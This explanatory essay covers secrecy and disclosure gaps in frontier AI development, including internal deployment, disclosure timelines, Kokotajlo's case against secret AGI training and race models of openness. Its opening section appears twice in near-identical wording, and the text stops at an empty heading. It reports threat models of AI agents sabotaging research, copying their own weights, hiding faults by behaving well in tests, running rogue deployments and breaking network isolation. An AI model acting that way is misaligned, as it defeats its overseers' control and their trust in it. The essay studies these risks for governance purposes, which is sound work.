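# Secrecy and delayed disclosure in AI research, and the threat from extremists

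## What is kept secret in AI development, and for how long

Secrecy in AI development means withholding information about an AI system, or the fact that it exists, from people outside the project that builds it. Most of this secrecy is temporary, though some systems never reach the public. Typically, a developer trains a new model, uses and tests it privately for weeks or months, and then announces it. The disclosure gap is the time between when a capability first exists inside the developer and when the developer publicly announces it.

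Developers have several reasons to keep their work secret. Competitors may copy it, and criminals or hostile states may misuse it. Developers may also fear backlash, a hostile public reaction that is mostly lawful, such as protests, boycotts or calls for regulation. They may also fear anti-technology extremism, which means supporting or using violence or sabotage against a technology, its makers or its infrastructure. Whether any of these reasons justifies secrecy depends a good deal on what the developer conceals, from whom, and for how long.

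### What a project can hide

A developer can disclose some parts of a project and keep others secret. Secrecy is most complete when the developer hides that the project exists. An established AI company can hardly hide that it trains models, but it can hide a particular one. OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck and Anders (2026) from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A developer may also admit that a model exists without saying what it can do or how well.

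How the developer built the system is a separate matter, which covers the training data, the algorithms and many small engineering choices. Buck and Anders give the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's size and amount of training data to its performance. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them.

A developer can also keep secret the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds that a thief could retrain the copy to remove its safety measures. Finally, a project can hide who works on it and where its offices and computers are, though this protects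 staff and buildings more than it protects the technology.

Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but kept the weights and the exact mix of training data private. The results appeared on 7 April 2026 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 240 pages on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

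### Who may know

A company's staff learn about its AI research first, but even they seldom know everything, because companies divide sensitive work into compartments. Buck and Anders guess that a well-connected outsider who became a technical employee would close somewhat more than half of the gap between their knowledge and the chief executive's.

Governments sometimes learn of a model early, as testers or regulators, but they depend heavily on what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators need to know which internal systems exist and what they can do before they can demand more information, but cannot find this out independently.

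Outside evaluators are specialists who get access to a company's models on agreed terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies could redact non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. They therefore disclosed information to METR but kept much of the control over what went beyond it.

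Partners are organisations that receive a system for a particular purpose, often under restrictions that do not apply to staff. The public gets access last, and may get a different version. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) described two configurations of one new model: Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards and is for general users, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted and is for trusted partners.

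### From training to release

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, uses a similar definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, whether or not outsiders can use it too. This is reasonable, because a released model can also do a great deal of damage if the company lets it rewrite the company's training systems. But unreleased models matter most for questions of secrecy.

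Mythos Preview was developed in the usual steps. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but declines harmful ones. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training and also keeps "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, for research and testing.

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The review, the company's first of this kind, was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic opened an early version to internal use. Development continued, and most of the published test results come from a later, final snapshot. Because staff were using the model before it was finished,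 "the end of training" is not a clear-cut date.

Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks such as cyberattack, loss of human control and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then decided to give access only to a small number of cybersecurity partners.

### Why an unreleased model can do harm

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explained why a safety test before release is not enough for powerful AI, and named three ways a model could harm the public before then. Such a test is enough for most products, such as cars, because the danger falls on the buyer.

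Someone could steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and the risk continues even if the company stops using the model. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. Either way, the launch-day test comes too late to prevent a theft.

Employees may misuse the model. They have access that customers do not, sometimes including access to the helpful-only versions. Their colleagues are the people most likely to notice any misuse.

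The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, could sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control. In early 2025 this was mostly an argument about the future. A few months later, Stix and colleagues added that internal systems might run with weaker safeguards, use large amounts of computing power, and have permission to change the code that trains their successors. They acknowledged that this was speculative, since almost no public evidence existed about how companies used their models internally.

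METR's 2026 risk report concluded that the four companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that could survive a determined effort to shut them down. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had broken through its network isolation. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* cites a report linking unreleased models to the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others; if that link is right, unreleased models have already harmed an outside company.

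METR also objected that when a company announces a model only at launch, it exposes people to a risk they do not know about and cannot prepare for. It gave the example of a model that can produce convincing photographs of any scene. People who do not know about the model may believe its pictures instead of distrusting them. But METR did not ask for full openness. It accepted that transparency sometimes reduces security, that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft, and that responsible disclosure need not be immediate.

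### How long the gap lasts

Companies rarely say when a capability first appeared, so the public figures come from scattered remarks in technical reports and system cards.

| System | Interval | From and to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 7 months | end of pretraining to release | Buck and Anders |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 6 months | internal availability to release | Stix and colleagues |
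| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | over a year | finished model, late 2022, to public availability, early 2024 | Stix and colleagues |
| o1 (OpenAI) | about 10 months | earliest known existence, November 2023, to release, September 2024 | Buck and Anders |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | at least 6 weeks | internal use to public announcement | Delaney and colleagues |

These intervals have slightly different start and end points. Some begin when a model finished a stage of training, others when staff could use it. Some end with a product, and one ends with an announcement. OpenAI said it spent the six months before GPT-4's release in March 2023 on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model, so it was not merely concealing the model. The gap for GPT-5 is sometimes given as three weeks. Delaney and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that gaps are shrinking, but they acknowledge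 in a footnote that it covers only the time METR had access. OpenAI may have had the model for much longer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that about three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement. He published the estimate in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He gave no data for it, and the essay had been in his drafts for a year, so the guess may suit 2024 better than 2025. It fits GPT-4 well enough, but the six-week gap for Mythos Preview is well below the range.

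Buck and Anders believe the gap has narrowed because competition pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. They estimate that an outsider who could see about two and a half months into the future would be as well informed as an insider. This is also a personal guess, though company staff they asked gave similar answers. I would not rely heavily on the trend.

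## What is kept secret in AI development, and for how long

Secrecy in AI development means withholding information about an AI system, or hiding its existence, from people outside the project that builds it. Most of this secrecy is temporary. A developer trains a new model, uses and tests it privately for weeks or months, and then announces it, though some systems never reach the public. The disclosure gap is the time between when the developer first has a capability and when it announces that capability publicly.

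AI developers may keep their work secret to prevent competitors from copying it and criminals or hostile states from misusing it. They may also fear backlash, a hostile public reaction that mostly takes lawful forms such as protests, boycotts or calls for regulation. They may also fear anti-technology extremism, which is support for, or use of, violence or sabotage against a technology, its makers or its infrastructure. Whether any of these motives justifies secrecy depends a good deal on what the developer conceals, from whom, and for how long.

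### What a project can hide

Developers can disclose some things about a project and keep others secret. Secrecy is most complete when they hide that the project exists. An established AI company can hardly hide that it trains models, but it can hide a particular one. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders, 2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

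A developer may also disclose that it is building models but not how capable they are. An employee of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, later said that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

How the developer built the system is a separate category of information, which covers the training data, the algorithms and many small engineering choices. Buck and Anders give the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of its training data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them.

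A project can also keep its model weights secret. These are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the system performs well. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, add that a thief could retrain the copy to remove its safety measures. Finally, a project can hide who works on it and where its offices and computers are, which protects staff and buildings more than it protects the technology.

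Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but kept the model's weights and exact mix of training data private. The results appeared on 7 April 2026 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 240 pages on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

### Who may know

Staff find out first, but even they seldom know everything, because companies divide sensitive work into compartments. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee knows somewhat more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

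Governments sometimes learn of a model early, as testers or regulators, but they depend heavily on what the company chooses to tell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, but would need that information to demand more of it.

AI companies give specialist outside evaluators access on agreed terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies could redact non-public information, and any of them could have left the exercise without the public knowing. They therefore disclosed substantial information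 to METR but kept much of the control over what went beyond it.

Partners are organisations that receive a system for a particular purpose, often with restrictions on how they use it. The public gets access last, and may get a different version. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) described two configurations of one new model. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general users, while Claude Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and is for trusted partners.

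### From training to release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own unreleased model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, uses a similar definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, whether or not outsiders can also use it. That definition is reasonable, because a released model can do a great deal of damage if the company lets it rewrite its own training systems, but unreleased models matter most for questions of secrecy.

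Mythos Preview illustrates the steps. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training and keeps "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, for research and testing.

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The review, the first of its kind at the company, was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic opened an early version to internal use. Staff were using the model while it was still being developed, so "the end of training" is not a precise date. Most of the published test results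 come from a later, final snapshot.

Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks such as cyberattack, loss of human control and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then decided to release it only to a small number of cybersecurity partners.

### Why an unreleased model can do harm

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explained why testing a powerful AI model for safety before release is not enough, and named three ways a model could harm the public before then. Testing before sale is enough for most products, such as cars, because the danger falls on the buyer.

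The risk that someone steals the weights begins as soon as they exist and continues even if the company stops using the model. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. Even so, the launch-day test comes too late to prevent an earlier theft.

Employees may misuse the model. They have access that customers do not, sometimes to helpful-only versions, and their colleagues are best placed to notice misuse.

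The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, could sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control. In early 2025 this was mostly an argument about the future. A few months later, Stix and colleagues added that internal systems might run with weaker safeguards, use large amounts of computing power, and have permission to change the code that trains their successors. They acknowledged that this was speculative, since almost no public evidence existed about how companies used their models internally.

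METR concluded in its 2026 risk report that the four companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not the means to make them highly robust against countermeasures. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had broken through its network isolation. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* cites a report linking unreleased models to the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. If that link is right, unreleased models have already harmed an outside company.

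METR also objected to secrecy because a company that announces a model only at launch exposes people to a risk they do not know about and cannot prepare for. Knowing that a model can produce convincing photographs of any scene, to use METR's example, lets people distrust such pictures, which they might otherwise believe. METR did not ask for full openness, and it accepted that transparency sometimes reduces security, that hiding a model's existence gives some protection, and that responsible disclosure need not be immediate.

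### How long the gap lasts

Companies rarely say when a capability first appeared, so public figures on how long they wait to disclose one come from scattered remarks, many in technical reports and system cards.

| System | Interval | From and to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 7 months | end of pretraining to release | Buck and Anders |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 6 months | internal availability to release | Stix and colleagues |
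| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | over a year | finished model, late 2022, to public availability, early 2024 | Stix and colleagues |
| o1 (OpenAI) | about 10 months | earliest known existence, November 2023, to release, September 2024 | Buck and Anders |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | at least 6 weeks | internal use to public announcement | Delaney and colleagues |

These intervals measure slightly different things. Some begin when a model finished a stage of training and others when staff could use it; most end with a release and one with an announcement. OpenAI also spent part of its six months with GPT-4 on safety testing, so the delay was not purely for secrecy. Delaney and colleagues cite a figure of three weeks, sometimes given for GPT-5, as a sign that gaps are shrinking, but they acknowledge in a footnote that this is only how long METR had access. OpenAI may have had the model for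 much longer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed in April 2025 that about three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and its announcement. He gave no data for this in his essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The essay had been in his drafts for a year, so the guess may suit 2024 better than 2025. GPT-4 fits the range well enough, but the six weeks for Mythos Preview is well below it.

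Buck and Anders believe the gap has narrowed because competition pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. They estimate that an outsider who could see about two and a half months into the future would be as well informed as an insider. This is also a personal guess, though company staff they asked gave similar answers.

The evidence for the narrowing comes from a handful of cases at two companies. These cases cannot include secrets that are still being kept or systems that their makers never intend to release. Stix and colleagues point to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that it will not release anything it builds before then.

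Kokotajlo expects longer periods of secrecy in future, and Buck and Anders think they could well return. If a company's models speed up its own research and it is confident of its lead, it has less need to sell them and more reason to keep them from competitors. Kokotajlo adds that its leaders would fear backlash and being shut down. A delay of the same length would also hide more, because more would happen during it.

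### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. They asked whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected public deployment, and 6 gave answers in between, such as that it would vary by company. By "internal" they generally meant closed to the public and to customers, but not necessarily to government. The paper's abstract reports a higher count, 17 of 25, for the broader claim that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such systems for their own use.

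The researchers cited competitive advantage as a reason to keep models internal in 12 interviews, and scarce computing power in 10, since a chip that serves customers cannot run experiments at the same time. They cited security in six. As reasons against keeping models internal, they mentioned the need for revenue and investment in 10 interviews and government intervention in seven. In three, they doubted that companies could keep such an advantage, given espionage and staff who change employers. The secrecy they foresaw was chiefly commercial, and the paper does not list fear of backlash or attack among the common reasons.

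Twenty answers cannot represent the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and referrals, and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the answers into categories.

A year later, some of what they expected was under discussion inside the companies, though for a different reason. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*), and some insiders wanted training to stop altogether. Neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI did say that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal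 does not make it safe, as METR had argued in January 2025.

### Simulation projects and the order of decisions

Similar questions face simulation projects, which emulate a brain in software or may create a mind by some other route. The boundary between these projects and other AI development is not sharp. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic described itself as "deeply uncertain" whether its model has experiences or interests that matter morally. In a project that does emulate a brain, the stored emulation is the counterpart of the weights, and a thief who copied it might be copying someone. Secrecy then also affects the possible mind itself, which is not one of the usual audiences.

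Any of these projects must first decide whether secrecy is justified. If it is, the project must decide which facts to withhold and from whom, and check that the law allows it to withhold them. It must then estimate how long the secret will hold, because a plan that depends on two years of secrecy is useless if a leak is likely within six months. If fear of violence is one reason for the secrecy, the project must also judge how serious the threat is, whether disclosure would raise or lower it, and how to protect people and sites without treating lawful critics as suspects. Finally, it must decide when and how to disclose.

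## Whether secrecy can be justified

In an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He predicts that a company that builds AGI will hide it for months while using it to automate research and build stronger systems. He accepts some secrecy and is fairly specific about which kinds go too far.

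### The case against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy leaves very few people to judge whether the system is safe. A few dozen employees would check whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. He expects the company to tell the president early, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it would consider the whistleblower a traitor. The White House would then hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them might leak.

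These few people would make mistakes, and nobody else could notice them. Some faults in an AI system stay visible until someone fixes them, but others lead the system to hide them, for example by behaving well during tests. Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few hidden faults, and thinks one could be catastrophic in a system that has wide permissions and is more capable than its overseers. He compares AI with rocketry, where engineers understand the physics well and have detailed simulations but still lose rockets in test flights.

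Even if the AI did exactly what its makers wanted, the makers would hold unprecedented power. They could tell it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also considers smaller temptations. For example, leaders who fear a trial for past reckless decisions might ask the AI how to avoid one.

He also thinks that secrecy would fail against foreign rivals, its main targets, because they would find out anyway. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders, he writes, kept it secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Similarly, the Chinese government would probably know about an American AGI project while the American public did not.

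Kokotajlo proposes a compromise between secrecy and publishing everything. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making the decisions. Scientists could study the models and examine the safety case, the developer's written argument that a system is safe enough. The weights would stay secure to keep them from terrorists. He suggests that companies publish a running list of their best internal results once their models reach agreed scores, and that they give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use. He also suggests letting employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

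He used to believe the opposite, because he thought openness would intensify the race to build AGI and whoever cut the most corners would win. By 2025 he thought rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a company announced, so only an international agreement could slow them down. He had also hoped that well-meaning people would get to AGI first, but now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse it. He says he isn't confident in this analysis, and is even less confident in his proposals.

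### How well the premises hold

So far, the prediction about numbers has been too pessimistic for 2026. Government testers and METR have examined unreleased models, though on terms that left the companies with much of the control. These cases also don't show what a company would do once it believed it had AGI.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a good reason to expect undetected mistakes. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on what a system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders who don't share their optimism should therefore help safety work more than they help the rest of development. Bostrom offers this as speculation, and adds that the effect may reverse for an exceptionally altruistic and careful team, because less conscientious outsiders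 would dilute its efforts. This exception is a problem because most teams probably think they qualify for it.

This supports independent expert review more than public disclosure. Several hundred experts bound by confidentiality could find many of the same faults. Kokotajlo estimates that his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, but he does not show how he got that range. In a footnote, he also guesses at the probabilities of different kinds of failure, but the percentages add up to 95 and he does not define two of the categories.

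He is right that people cannot resist a takeover they don't know about, but knowing about it may not be enough. He admits that under his proposals the same small group would still make the decisions, although more people would take part in the discussion. Knowing would help only if courts, legislators or employees could act in time on what they learned.

The claim that rivals will find out anyway is the weakest of the four. It rests on one historical example, and others count against it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes South Africa's nuclear programme, which put secrecy ahead of speed. South Africa completed its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel there, but other governments did not realise how far the programme had advanced.

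Even if Chinese intelligence does learn everything, other American companies may not. A public list of internal results would show them what is possible, hint at which research to copy, and help them raise money to catch up. This may not matter if everyone is already racing at close to full speed, which is the claim that changed Kokotajlo's mind, but he gives no evidence for it. If competitors could still move money and staff into the race, disclosure would have a downside that he leaves out.

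### The case for secrecy

A developer could reply to Kokotajlo that some information helps people do harm. His compromise protects the weights, but disclosure could still show thieves that a model is worth stealing. A detailed safety case may reveal where the safeguards are weak. If ten thousand researchers had access to unreleased models, a criminal could get in by hijacking any one of their accounts. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks companies and governments will tend to exaggerate this risk.

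An announcement can also start a race or speed one up. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. He then quickly changed his priorities, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the first American satellite followed within four months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which states are more willing to pause work on superintelligence when they are moderately unsure that anyone can build it. A company that announces a breakthrough reduces that doubt.

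A lead may also allow a company to be careful. In an example of Bostrom's, engineers need six months to design, install and test a control mechanism after the rest of an AI is finished. A company with a year's lead has time for this, but if its lead were only two weeks, stopping would let a less careful developer overtake it. The same applies if safety measures make the AI slower or less capable.

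The reaction to an announcement may stop a project that would have done a great deal of good. Bostrom gives the example of genetically modified crops in Europe. Some people believe that scientists and officials there would have let a useful technology go ahead if the public had been less involved. He also points out that almost 1 per cent of the world's people die each year. If advanced AI could greatly reduce that number, delaying it by a year could result in tens of millions more deaths. Someone who believed this about their own project would feel a strong duty to keep it secret.

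But this last argument assumes that the project is safe and beneficial, which is usually what its opponents dispute. The same people who may be fooling themselves about safety would also decide that the public could not be trusted to judge it. The arguments from misuse and racing are better, since an outsider can agree with them without accepting the developer's opinion of its own work.

### Different kinds of openness

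Bostrom treats openness as a set of separate choices. A developer can publish its safety methods and keep its code private, or explain its goals without giving its latest results. He judges each choice by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls such an AI uses it for the common good.

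Openness could affect both problems by speeding up AI development, but he thinks this effect is fairly small. He gives more weight to the risk that sharing algorithms will keep developers close together and make it harder for them to pause, and to the benefit of letting outsiders see more, so that they can help with safety and governments can plan ahead. His conclusions depend on the type of information.

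| What the developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Scientific results and source code | Useful in the near term, but risky late in a race because it brings competitors closer together |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, provided that it does not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: helps society prepare and oversee, but may intensify the race |
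| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, and may build trust between competitors |

Timing complicates the entry on science and code. A project could publish freely while advanced AI is far off and stop later, since early results will have spread by then anyway. But if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, others have no reason to believe it will share the eventual benefits. Bostrom saw the promise to share them as one of the main attractions of openness.

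Kokotajlo's compromise fits this table well. He wants companies to be open about safety, goals and governance, and to keep the weights closed. If he and Bostrom disagree, it is about capabilities, which Kokotajlo would publish and Bostrom is undecided about. Bostrom's worry comes partly from a mathematical model he had helped build four years earlier.

### How knowledge of rivals can raise the risk

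*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. This AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

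A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, for each of three states of knowledge.

In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so the better chance adds εse/μ to its expected payoff. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which subtracts ε/n. These two effects are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

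If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', strong teams can take precautions because they are likely to win anyway, while weak teams take risks. The equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A reckless team wins only when every team in the race is weak, which becomes unlikely as μ grows.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. The second team can overtake by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. It prefers defeat only when s is at or below Δ/e, so the leader cuts its precautions to that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. This can happen even when both teams are excellent,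 if they are close in capability and know it.

For a race between two teams, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher μ means that ability matters more relative to cutting corners. With full enmity and μ = 2, publishing everyone's capabilities raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. With less enmity and μ = 1, it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when enmity and μ are both low, and keep their knowledge to themselves when either is higher. They call the danger of sharing an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. They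 add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

Complete ignorance is the safest state in the table, but a company cannot choose it today. In 2013 the authors thought it was close to the real situation, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that has spent months testing a model knows a fair amount about its own capability and can decide only whether to tell others.

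### What happens when luck plays a part

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Their model has two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and it keeps most of the earlier set-up. The first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

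where k is a state's capability minus its safety level. The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state with a lead of 0.1 in k wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m becomes infinitely large, the model turns into the earlier one.

When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so both states are more careful. The change is greatest for close rivals who know that they are close, because they have the strongest reason to cut corners in a decisive race and lose it quickly as m falls and luck matters more. In the main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when it is below.

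Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when a new technology builds on an existing one and researchers are confident about the remaining steps. Scaling laws make progress more predictable, which suggests a high value. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, m is lower and openness about capabilities is safer.

The paper illustrates its model with four historical cases, two of which show that information can have opposite effects. After Sputnik, the United States hurried because it knew it was close behind. In the late 1950s it also hurried to build long-range missiles, but this time because it lacked reliable information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was boasting about missiles he did not have, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four,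 while they had 40. Reliable information might have prevented some of this build-up. But the United States went on to produce more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, even after learning the truth, so fear of being behind cannot be the whole explanation. The four cases are also a weak test of the model, because they were chosen to fit its four situations.

### What the race models leave out

Both models assume that safety and speed trade off directly and that one winner takes the prize. They also assume that each team knows exactly how safe its AI is, so no team wrongly believes it has taken full precautions. Kokotajlo's main worry is that a small, isolated group will make that mistake, so we can't use the models to judge whether openness would prevent more disasters by catching errors than it would cause by making the race closer. The models also leave out regulators and outside reviewers.

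In the main version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, too, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, and both states take fewer precautions because each bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. The extension is closer to AI development, where the company in second place can also do damage.

The teams cannot agree to stop, whereas *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that can. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did. If the firms cannot see clearly whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out and hoping the others will give up first. Secrecy may help a company keep its lead, but it also makes it harder for everyone to stop together.

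Some evidence suggests that people react to their place in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices followed the state of the competition more than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. But the risk in this game fell on the player who took it, while an AI disaster would also hurt people who had no part in the decision.

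The models give a company a reason not to tell a close and hostile rival exactly how capable its latest system is, but no reason to keep this from a regulator or an evaluator who will not pass it on.

### Could the company defend its secrecy in public?

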